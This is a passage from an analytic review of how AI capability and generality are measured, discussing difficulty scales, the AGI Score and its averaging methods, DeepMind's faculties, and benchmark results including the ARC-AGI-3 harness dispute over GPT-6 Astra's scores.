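A profile is closer to the ordinary meaning of generality than a single curve is, because it separates kinds of ability. A system with similar scores on all 18 scales is more even than one that scores 5 in mathematics and 1 in social understanding. In their supplementary material, Zhou and colleagues suggest deriving a measure of generality from the profile. Its value would depend on the list of scales. Splitting mathematics into six scales, for example, would give mathematics six times the influence.

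### Predicting success on new tasks

A good description of difficulty should predict which questions a model will get right. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained an assessor, a simple statistical program that estimates the model's chance of success from a question's ratings. They measured how often the assessor gave a higher chance to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong, which guessing would achieve 50% of the time.

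On new questions from familiar tasks, the average was 84%. It fell to 81% when the researchers left whole tasks out of the training data, and to 75% when they left out whole benchmarks. The estimated chances were also accurate, with average errors of about 1, 2 and 4 percentage points respectively.

The strongest competitor was a language model with 8 billion parameters, trained to predict success from the text of the question. It matched the ratings on familiar tasks but fell to 79% on new tasks, and it did considerably worse on new benchmarks. It also took about 300 hours on a graphics processor, while the assessors took about 4 seconds per model on a laptop chip once the questions had been rated.

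This is unusually good evidence that a measure predicts something outside the data used to build it. It supports the ratings more directly than it supports the ability profiles, because the assessors used only the ratings and each model's past results. The researchers excluded tasks with long answers or several valid answers, as well as questions on which two automated graders disagreed. Since an employee's day consists largely of such tasks, we can infer little from this evidence about real work.

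### Who decides what is difficult

All these results depend on the difficulty scale. Reversing the 0-to-4 scale would make system C perfectly general and system A as specialised as possible. Nobody would completely reverse a sensible scale, but people and machines do find different tasks hard. A calculator easily multiplies two eight-digit numbers, which most people find hard, but fails at tasks people find easy, so it looks extremely specialised on a human difficulty scale. On a scale based on the number of computing steps, its success at multiplication would look less strange.

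Ranking tasks by difficulty isn't enough to compare capability either. Suppose a researcher keeps the order but squares every difficulty value. System A solved everything up to 2 and now solves everything up to 4, so its capability rises from 2 to 4. System B solved half of everything up to 4 and now solves half of everything up to 16, so its capability rises from 2 to 8. B is now twice as capable as A, although neither system has changed. A remains perfectly general, because stretching the scale doesn't create gaps below its limit. Comparing capability therefore requires a scale with equal steps, which Lewis says AI researchers lack.

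In the iris experiment, the choice of difficulty measure changed which program ranked as most capable and which ranked as most general. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested the same 419 programs on the same 150 flowers with two reasonable measures of difficulty. The most capable program was a neural network under one measure and a linear discriminant, a much simpler method, under the other.

Their main answer is to base difficulty on the task itself. A designer can count the odours a rat must remember, or estimate the computation needed to continue a letter series. For the letter series, they used a measure that combines a program's length with its running time. It predicted reasonably well which series people would find hard, even though it was not based on human results. But program length depends on the choice of reference machine, as it does in Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence.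 The researchers hope for a universal measure of difficulty but don't claim to have one.

A low generality score can also have two explanations. The rats scored only 0.28 for generality because their success barely depended on the number of odours. They might have had patchy memories, or the number of odours might not be what made the task hard. Choosing whichever difficulty measure gave the highest generality would be circular, because it would assume that the rats were general.

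Zhou and colleagues instead define a question's difficulty by the share of people who can answer it. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10<sup>*l*−1</sup> can answer a question at level *l*, or one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. They based these proportions loosely on how many people reach each stage of education, and leave checking them to later work. Their formal rule assigns a question the "highest" level at which a group of 10<sup>*l*</sup> people would almost always include someone who could answer it. They must mean the lowest, since any larger group would also include such a person.

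With this anchor, adding a new AI system to the study doesn't change the scores of the others. The scores still depend on the human population, because the proportion of people who can answer a chemistry question varies between countries and generations. According to the supplementary material, every list of abilities is "culture-laden".

Zhou and colleagues claim that their levels form a ratio scale, so that level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3. By this they mean that doubling the level halves the log-odds of success, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. But on an S-shaped logistic curve, log-odds fall by a fixed amount per level, so doubling the level doesn't generally halve them. For example, a model with an ability of 4 might have log-odds of 3 at level 1, 2 at level 2 and 0 at level 4. The ratio scale remains a design aim that the experiments didn't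 establish.

Models of different sizes work reasonably well as the judge. Five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 questions, with three people rating each one, and settled the larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with these human ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good. DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.83, and a much smaller Llama model reached 0.74. However, all the human raters had helped to write the paper, and some questions were beyond their expertise. Researchers can change what a rating means when they reuse it. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales to choose small, representative sets of test questions, but describes each rating as how much an ability contributes to success, rather than how much of that ability the question requires. These can differ, because a question that depends entirely on arithmetic may need only very simple arithmetic.

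The most convincing answer to the objection is that scales that forecast success on unfamiliar benchmarks have captured something about difficulty, whoever wrote them. Zhou and colleagues also found that their ratings predicted better than two other ways of classifying questions, including Bloom's taxonomy, a well-known scheme for educational goals. Better predictions can show that one set of scales is more useful than another, but several sets might predict equally well and still rank systems differently.

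The scales also need harder questions. OpenAI's o1 model, from December 2024, answered 84.3% of the battery correctly, and the battery has few good questions at level 5 or above. Some models' estimated abilities exceed 5 only because the curve is extrapolated beyond the data and fitted with an artificial point that assumes complete failure at level 20. New questions could extend the scales without changing what the existing levels mean, but few people can reliably rate the difficulty of problems that only one person in a million could solve. Human working time is another possible measure of difficulty, though it also depends on whose time is measured.

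## Scoring AI against the range of human mental abilities

Zhou and colleagues' 18 scales describe what test questions require. Other researchers start with the mental abilities that psychologists have found in people and score AI systems on each. Most want to know how close AI is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people across the whole range of mental work.

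### Levels of AGI

In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", which rate a system's performance against that of people. An "Emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person, a "Competent" one does at least as well as the median skilled adult, and "Expert" and "Virtuoso" systems reach the 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The levels apply separately to narrow and general systems, so a chess program can be Superhuman at chess while a chatbot that does many things passably is only Emerging. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, which runs from a tool under a person's control to an independent agent.

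*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* recounts that Morris and colleagues rated the leading language models as Emerging AGI. They thought the usual meaning of "AGI" matched the Competent level, which no public system had reached. The levels provided a shared vocabulary but no fixed list of tasks, so two people could place the same system at different levels without either being wrong.

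### Ten abilities with equal weight

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides a list of tasks and defines AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of current AI.

The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which has shaped almost all the major IQ tests that psychologists give to individuals. Psychologists built the theory with factor analysis, looking for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. For example, people who know many words also tend to know many facts, so vocabulary and general knowledge belong to the same broad ability. The theory has three layers, with the g factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing in the middle,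 and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

The psychologist Kevin McGrew, who co-wrote the paper with Hendrycks, had earlier listed 16 broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes how Hendrycks and colleagues dropped the physical and sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and formed ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth 10 points, and the total is the "AGI Score".

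| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Find the area of a rectangle inside a quarter-circle | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities with few direct flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
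| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

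Many of the tests have a pass mark. To earn the 2 points for common sense, a system must score above 85% on a benchmark about everyday physical situations and above 80% on another about everyday moral judgements. A model that improved from 60% to 84% on the first benchmark would earn no points, while a further two percentage points could earn it both. The same gain in the AGI Score can therefore reflect different gains in ability.

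To pass a science subject, a system needs the top mark in its Advanced Placement exam, which American high school students take. Passing physics, chemistry or biology earns 1 point, and passing any two earns the maximum of 2, so a system could get full marks without passing biology.

The retrieval tests also check whether a system invents facts. One question asks which strategy won Napoleon his South African campaign, although he never fought there. GPT-4 and GPT-5 each earned 4 of the 6 points for producing ideas and words quickly, but neither earned any of the 4 points for not inventing facts.

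GPT-5 scores 30 points higher than GPT-4. Mathematics and reasoning account for 13 of those points, and vision and hearing account for another 10. The version of GPT-4 that was scored had no vision or hearing, so a third of the measured progress comes from adding these abilities rather than from better performance on tasks GPT-4 could already attempt.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the domains equally is a choice. McGrew's list treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, while the battery counts them as two. Merging them and averaging over nine domains would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 61%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 28%. These differences are small, but a larger change in the weights could raise or lower GPT-5's total a lot, because the model has full marks in two domains and none in a third.

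The scores are precise, but the human standard behind them is less certain. Hendrycks and colleagues set pass marks without giving the whole battery to a sample of adults, so nobody knows what a typical graduate would score, though it would almost certainly be below 100%. Often only about a fifth of the students who take an Advanced Placement exam get the top mark, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that a perfect score on their battery would require mastery of every domain, not just a college degree.

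The battery specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can test a system by hand with the best questions available at the time, which makes it harder for developers to train on the answers. But two graders could give the same system different scores, and a difference in scores between years could come from the questions.

On 19 August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, too few to show a trend. Even so, in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expect ordinary research and engineering to supply most of what is missing. In a later note on the article, Adam Khoja, who helped write the definition, repeated his forecast of a 50% chance that some system will score at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

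A system can't reach an AGI Score of 95% without earning at least half the points for long-term memory storage, where both models scored zero. The blog post *Continual Learning* argues that such abilities can't be forecast because there is no curve to extend. That claim is too strong, since people can forecast a breakthrough by judging how promising the research looks, though the AGI Score contributes little to such a forecast.

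### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

Adding up scores across abilities lets a system make up for complete failure in one by doing well in others. Suppose one system scores 1 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth, while another scores 0.6 on all ten. The first has the higher arithmetic mean, 0.90 against 0.60. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, reverses the order. The first system gets 0 because one of its scores is 0, while the second still gets 0.60.

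Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate performance in every essential domain, so a measure should penalise imbalance. He uses a family of averages called power means:

AGI<sub>p</sub> = [ (1/*n*) Σ *s*<sub>i</sub><sup>p</sup> ]<sup>1/p</sup>

Here *s*<sub>i</sub> is the score in domain *i* and *n* is the number of domains. The exponent *p* sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when *p* = 1 and the harmonic mean when *p* = −1. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the lowest score as *p* falls without limit. Fourati averages the results for every *p* from −1 to 1 instead of choosing one exponent.

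| Model | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −0.5 | *p* = −1 | Average over the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

These calculations use an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5, which Hendrycks and colleagues have since revised to 57%. A rough check of the last column, counting the two end values at half weight, gives (29 + 50 + 16 + 0 + 0)/4, or about 24%.

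GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, which would normally make its geometric mean zero. The middle of its row shows 16% because Fourati replaces every zero with a tiny positive number to keep the calculation from breaking down. A floor of a millionth of full marks gives roughly the reported 16%, while a floor of 1% would give about 39%. The choice of floor is arbitrary, because no test can distinguish a memory that works one time in a million from one that never works, and it also affects the final average.

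Strict averages also make progress look sudden. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for memory storage and is otherwise unchanged. Its arithmetic mean would rise by 3 points, while its geometric mean, calculated strictly from the current scores, would rise from 0% to about 54%.

In support, Fourati compares these scores with results on other benchmarks. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a hard set of reasoning problems. This is weak evidence because it involves only two models and percentages from different tests have no common unit, so a harder or easier set of puzzles would have produced a different match.

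A strict average doesn't distinguish a missing ability from a very hard test, as a second experiment shows. Fourati applied the same method to four models' scores on 17 ordinary benchmarks, and Gemini 3 Pro came first with 67%. GPT-5.1 had an arithmetic mean of 58%, but its harmonic mean works out at about 11%, largely because it scored 1% on one set of very difficult mathematics contest problems. Without that set, its harmonic mean would be about 28%. GPT-5.1 also scored 94% on another mathematics contest, so it didn't lack mathematical ability.

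Someone who was born deaf and communicates by signing might score zero for auditory processing, and so zero overall on a strict geometric mean, but nobody would conclude that this person lacks general intelligence. Fourati's argument works only for essential abilities, and the battery doesn't establish which those are. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that the total can mislead, since a system with 90% overall but no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores. Fourati also accepts that no single number captures general intelligence.

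### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues avoid the problem by not calculating a total. They complain that earlier attempts neither cover all of human thinking nor compare machines properly with people. Their own list has eight basic faculties:

- perception
- generation, which covers speech, text and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means knowing and controlling one's own thinking
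- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

Two of the ten abilities, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight basic ones. Burnell and colleagues suspect that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten would fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

The proposed protocol has three stages. Evaluators first give the system many secret tasks that vary in format and in how hard people find them. They then give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults, which would provide the human data that the AGI Score lacks. Finally, they calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each of the ten faculties, and plot the results as a profile.

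Percentiles on separate faculties are easy to misread. A system at the human median on all ten faculties beats half the sample on each one, but it may be a different half each time. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be worse than the system on all ten. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the true share would be higher, but still less than half. If a system is at the 99th percentile on every faculty, up to 10% of the sample could still beat it on at least one, although Burnell and colleagues say such a system could match almost anyone in the sample across the board.

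A percentile also has a ceiling. It can show whether a system has caught up with people but not how far ahead it is, because it can't separate two systems that both beat everyone in the sample. The AGI Score has the same limit. GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics, so no later advance in mathematics can raise its score.

The framework is still a plan, and Burnell and colleagues have published profiles only of hypothetical systems. They say good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and they are working with academics to build new ones.

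The two frameworks also differ on what counts as part of the system being tested. Burnell and colleagues test the whole product, including built-in tools, and assess what it can do rather than how it does it. Hendrycks and colleagues switch off web search for some tests and describe looking facts up as a "contortion" that hides unreliable recall. A chatbot that kept written notes on each conversation might therefore score well on memory under the first approach, while someone following the second could object that the notes only compensate for its lack of memory.

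### Whether the human mind is the right template

The simplest argument for scoring AI against human abilities is that people are the only example of general intelligence available to study. Psychologists have also spent more than a century developing tests that isolate one ability at a time, which helps because one strength in a machine can mask a weakness. For example, a language model that can't store memories can reread the entire history of a project before each reply. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of computation and fails when a task involves days or weeks of material. A question about yesterday's conversation would reveal the missing memory, but an ordinary coding test might never do so.

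Burnell and colleagues more modestly offer their list of abilities as a practical starting point, without claiming that it describes how AI systems work. They think it likely that some parts of human thinking don't matter for machines and that machines have processes people lack.

The main objection is that CHC theory describes differences among people. It groups two tests under the same ability when the same people tend to do well on both, so the groupings could be different for AI models. Researchers can check this by running a factor analysis on AI models' scores, but the lists of abilities in these two frameworks come from research on people.

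GPT-5's scores give a reason to doubt that the human groupings of abilities apply to AI. It has full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. A person could have this profile only after an injury or illness, because nobody learns calculus without forming memories. GPT-5 learned its mathematics during training, which is a separate process from anything it does in conversation. "The ability to learn and remember" covers both kinds of learning in people, but a language model's score for memory storage describes only what happens after training.

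A test can also measure something different in a machine than in a person. Remembering a short list of words is hard for people because they can hold only a few items in mind at once. A language model can usually refer back to the list in its input, so the test mostly checks whether it can follow the instructions. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for working memory with text, even though GPT-5 was better at handling long documents.

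In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) warn against the "ascription fallacy", the assumption that a machine that performs like a person must work like one. Their example is Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained on more than ten million decisions by people in 160 psychology experiments. Its developers suggested that it could lead to a unified theory of the mind because it predicted people's choices so well. Da Pelo and colleagues gave other language models a description of one of the experiments, without training them on it, and found that some predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. If very different systems can produce the same behaviour, the behaviour alone isn't enough to identify the mechanism behind it.

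Da Pelo and colleagues were criticising a theory of human thinking, not a scorecard for AI, and Burnell and colleagues can reply that they don't claim machines think as people do. But psychologists expect a person who does well on one memory test to do well on others because the same mechanism is probably behind the results. Without a shared mechanism, researchers have to show that the same inference works for machines. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score doesn't directly predict automation, and Burnell and colleagues present the link between weak faculties and real failures as a hypothesis.

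There is some evidence that human categories can help predict a machine's success even if they don't describe how the machine works. Many of Zhou and colleagues' 18 scales have names that a psychologist would recognise, and ratings on those scales predicted which unfamiliar questions a model would answer correctly. The CHC domains and Google DeepMind's faculties haven't yet been shown to predict success in this way.

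Research on people also doesn't settle which abilities belong on the list. Both frameworks list ten, but Hendrycks and colleagues make mathematics, literacy and speed each worth a tenth of the total score, while Burnell and colleagues list attention, metacognition and social cognition separately. Burnell and colleagues leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, though they still want evaluators to measure it. A fast but socially inept system could therefore look better on the first list than on the second. Both lists are reasonable for asking whether AI has matched people, but there is little reason to think either describes the natural structure of intelligence in machines.

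### Rating the rival definitions

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (June 2026), J. E. Aguilera Briones compares definitions of AGI without proposing another. The paper sorts them into five families by what they count as an achievement: performing tasks, replacing workers, having a certain set of capabilities, matching a human psychological profile, or learning new skills efficiently. A sixth position holds that "AGI" is too vague for a yes-or-no answer. Aguilera Briones rates each on five criteria for how well it could settle a public dispute.

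He then tests the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he finds that the claim holds only under the task-performance family. It fails under the capability, psychological and learning families, and it can't be judged under the economic family without data on how many workers AI has replaced. It fails under the psychological family because Hendrycks and colleagues' definition requires AI to match a well-educated adult in all ten domains, not just outperform one on "many" tasks.

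Aguilera Briones chose, grouped and rated the definitions himself, and he says that others need to repeat the exercise before anyone treats it as validated. The ratings are therefore weak evidence, but they show how much the verdict depends on the definition chosen, because the systems were the same in every case.

He also asks who wrote each definition, who profits from it, who certifies the results and who can change it. He thinks a company's interest in a definition makes it less suitable as a public standard, though not false. This applies to Google DeepMind, which builds AI systems and produced both "Levels of AGI" and the ten faculties. The independent audits that Burnell and colleagues propose would let outsiders check the tasks and the results, but Google DeepMind would still have chosen the faculties.

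## Benchmarks with fixed tasks and tests of learning new ones

Most claims about AI progress rest on individual benchmarks rather than on full lists of mental abilities. Some benchmarks mainly test what a system can do with knowledge it already has. Others test how well it learns an unfamiliar task on the spot, which is closer to what Chollet means by intelligence. A benchmark tests this kind of learning only if the system hasn't practised similar tasks.

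The table gives an early and a recent result for two exams and three tests of learning. The set-ups differ, so it shows how quickly the room for improvement shrank on each test rather than exact rates of progress.

| Test | Released | Early result | Best result in September 2026 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Below 10% | 65.0%, with tools |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% | 97.6%, on a corrected version |
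| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 20% (2020 competition) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (2025 competition) | 95.0% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.50% | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |

### Exams for experts

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, with answers that a program can check. Its hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. When Tier 4 launched, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Fourteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for the company's flagship model, reported a score of 97.6%. According to QbitAI, Astra then solved the last problem still unsolved by any AI, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

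The current version of Tier 4 has 43 problems, so each is worth more than 2 percentage points. OpenAI's announcement listed scores of 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 83.0% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. With standard errors of 5 or 6 points, these scores don't show which model is better. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, citing Fortune, reports that OpenAI changed Fable 5.1's score to 78% after the launch and then to 83%.

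Humanity's Last Exam, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, covers many academic subjects. Its designers collected questions from experts and kept those that leading models couldn't answer, which guaranteed low scores at first. A new model could do better just by having different gaps in its knowledge. In OpenAI's comparison, Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% and Astra 57.2%. Both models had tools, so the scores may reflect skill at looking things up or calculating as well as knowledge.

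Neither exam has an obvious human baseline. A specialist might answer the questions in her own field and almost none of the others, so a model can outscore any one person overall but do worse than the relevant expert on each question.

### Puzzles that require little knowledge

The ARC-AGI tests use puzzles that depend on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and counting. In ARC-AGI-1, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For instance, if the largest shape turns blue in every example, the answer is the new grid with its largest shape in blue.

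*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives a history of the ARC tests, which the foundation runs. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, scored about 20% with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Training language models on more text did little to raise scores. The best competition score reached 53.5% in 2024 with test-time training, in which a model adjusts itself while it works on the test puzzles. Late that year, OpenAI's o1 and o3 models made rapid progress by reasoning at length before answering.

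ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but requires several steps of reasoning. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) explains that each step depends on the result of the one before. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure people could solve them. The 2025 competition winner scored 24% with a fairly small model. By September 2026, Astra had scored 95.0%.

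### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the examples in each puzzle contain all the evidence a solver gets. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small video games whose rules the player has to find by playing. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) distinguishes adapting across tasks, which the earlier puzzles test, from adapting within a task as new evidence arrives.

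The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the controls may include up to five keys, an undo button and clicking on any cell. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody tells the player the controls or the aim. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and required each game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the test. Every game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones.

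There are 25 public games for demonstration and 110 private ones, in two sets of 55. The foundation tests commercial models on the "semi-private" set, which carries a small risk of leaking because the models run on outside servers.

A model's score depends on how many moves it needs. If the human baseline for a level is *h* moves and the AI takes *a* moves, the score for that level is:

*S* = [min(1.15, *h*/*a*)]²

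An AI that takes 100 moves when the baseline is 10 scores (10/100)², or 1%. The cap of 1.15 prevents one lucky shortcut from dominating the average. According to the paper, a level can score up to 115%, but its formula squares the cap, which gives 132%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose the baseline is 20 moves on every level, and an AI completes the first three levels in 20, 40 and 25 moves before getting stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25, 0.64, 0 and 0, so its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.64)/15, or 22.8%. The score for a game also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 40% here. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

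Squaring makes steady progress look like acceleration. An AI that finishes every level in four times the baseline number of moves scores 6.25%. A later model that needs half as many moves scores 25%, and one that halves the number again scores 100%.

The score counts only moves, so the time a model spends thinking between them doesn't affect it. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation hoped this scoring method would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI systems learn.

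### What "humans can solve 100%" means

The foundation recorded 486 members of the public playing 414 candidate games. It paid them a fee plus $5 for each game they completed. Ten people attempted each game, and the foundation accepted it only if at least two of them finished every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each accepted game, not that a typical person could solve them all.

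The baseline for a level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it, so it excludes everyone who didn't finish. Alberto writes in the newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score over 90%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but its estimate fits the foundation's selection rule better than Alberto's does. The average would probably be lower on the private games, which are harder.

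The foundation has changed the baseline once. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the original rule, which used the second-best of the ten players as the baseline and gave no credit for beating that player. In the scores published at the time, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37% and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.25%. In the April revision, Opus 4.6 led with 0.50% and Gemini had 0.40%.

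Scores stayed near zero for a few months, then rose quickly. Alberto lists 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Astra followed in September.

### One model with two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember.

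With the Standard harness, a model loses its private reasoning after every move and keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter preserves the private reasoning and condenses long histories into summaries, a process called compaction. OpenAI had shown in July that turning on both features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text it produced to about a sixth.

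Memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, well above its score on the Standard harness with maximum effort. More reasoning didn't always help on the Standard harness, where Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning and 17.5% with a little.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies through the same simple interface. It uses the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. The Provider Adapter score is closer to the performance customers get, because OpenAI uses the same two settings in its own products. It is also arguably a fairer comparison with people, because they remember their plans from one move to the next.

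Measuring progress, however, requires running both models with the same harness. OpenAI's results table lists Astra at 99.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% and Opus 5 at 30.2%, with a footnote about Astra's harness. TNW, which admits its own launch coverage repeated the comparison with Sol, says the like-for-like figures are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, which is still a very large gain.

Even a shared harness might favour some models. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked certain features. Models trained to rely on their reasoning from earlier steps may also lose more performance than others when a harness discards it.

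The foundation has good reason to be wary of custom harnesses. In its early tests, a harness from researchers at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but left it at 0% on another game. The researchers had in effect supplied a strategy that worked only on some games. This objection applies less to the Provider Adapter, because retaining a model's reasoning doesn't give it any information about the games. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* calls the adapter proprietary and inaccessible to rivals, but TNW says it uses documented features that any developer can call.

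Results from other harnesses make Astra's lead harder to interpret. TNW reports that Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. If that harness added no game-specific help, much of the gap between Opus 5 and Astra would reflect how well each performs with poor memory rather than how well each learns.

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model worked out a game, it generally played about as efficiently as a person, although the foundation had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even when they succeeded. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

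### When unfamiliar tasks become familiar

Keeping questions secret prevents a model from memorising the answers, but not from practising on similar questions. The ARC Prize Foundation thinks models practised in this way for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not their developers intended it. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, check its own solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The private puzzles would then differ from the training puzzles only in their details.

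Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was evidently trained on plenty of ARC-AGI material. ARC-AGI puzzles reach a model as grids of numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither the test's name nor which colour each number stood for. Yet the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, which matches ARC-AGI's colour code. This doesn't prove that the model couldn't have solved the puzzles without that training.

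The designers of ARC-AGI-3 responded by making the private games deliberately unlike the public ones. Even so, The Decoder points out that Opus 5, unlike earlier models, was still in development after the format became public. ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's score to better reasoning. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and roughly tied with two other models. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on games of this kind, although his test can't show what Anthropic used in training.

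These results mean that a rising score on ARC-AGI-3 could reflect better learning, more experience with puzzle games, or both. The gains may still be real, since practice on many such games could improve exploration and planning in general. Separating better learning from more experience would require knowing what was in the training data, which is the part of Chollet's definition that outsiders are least able to check.

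### The claim about AGI

OpenAI says Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. At a news conference on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back and say AGI was created "about this time", and that "it might be about this model". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the launch materials don't formally claim AGI.

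ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but says it isn't claiming that the model is AGI. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

This is a sound reason. A system that can't learn simple games that ordinary people can learn lacks a skill the definition requires, so failure can rule out AGI. Success can't establish it, because the system might still lack other required skills. OpenAI's charter defines AGI differently, as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Puzzle games provide little evidence about that. OpenAI's own tests of office work are more relevant, and Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which involves automating workflows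 with several steps.

### Wrong answer keys and partial credit

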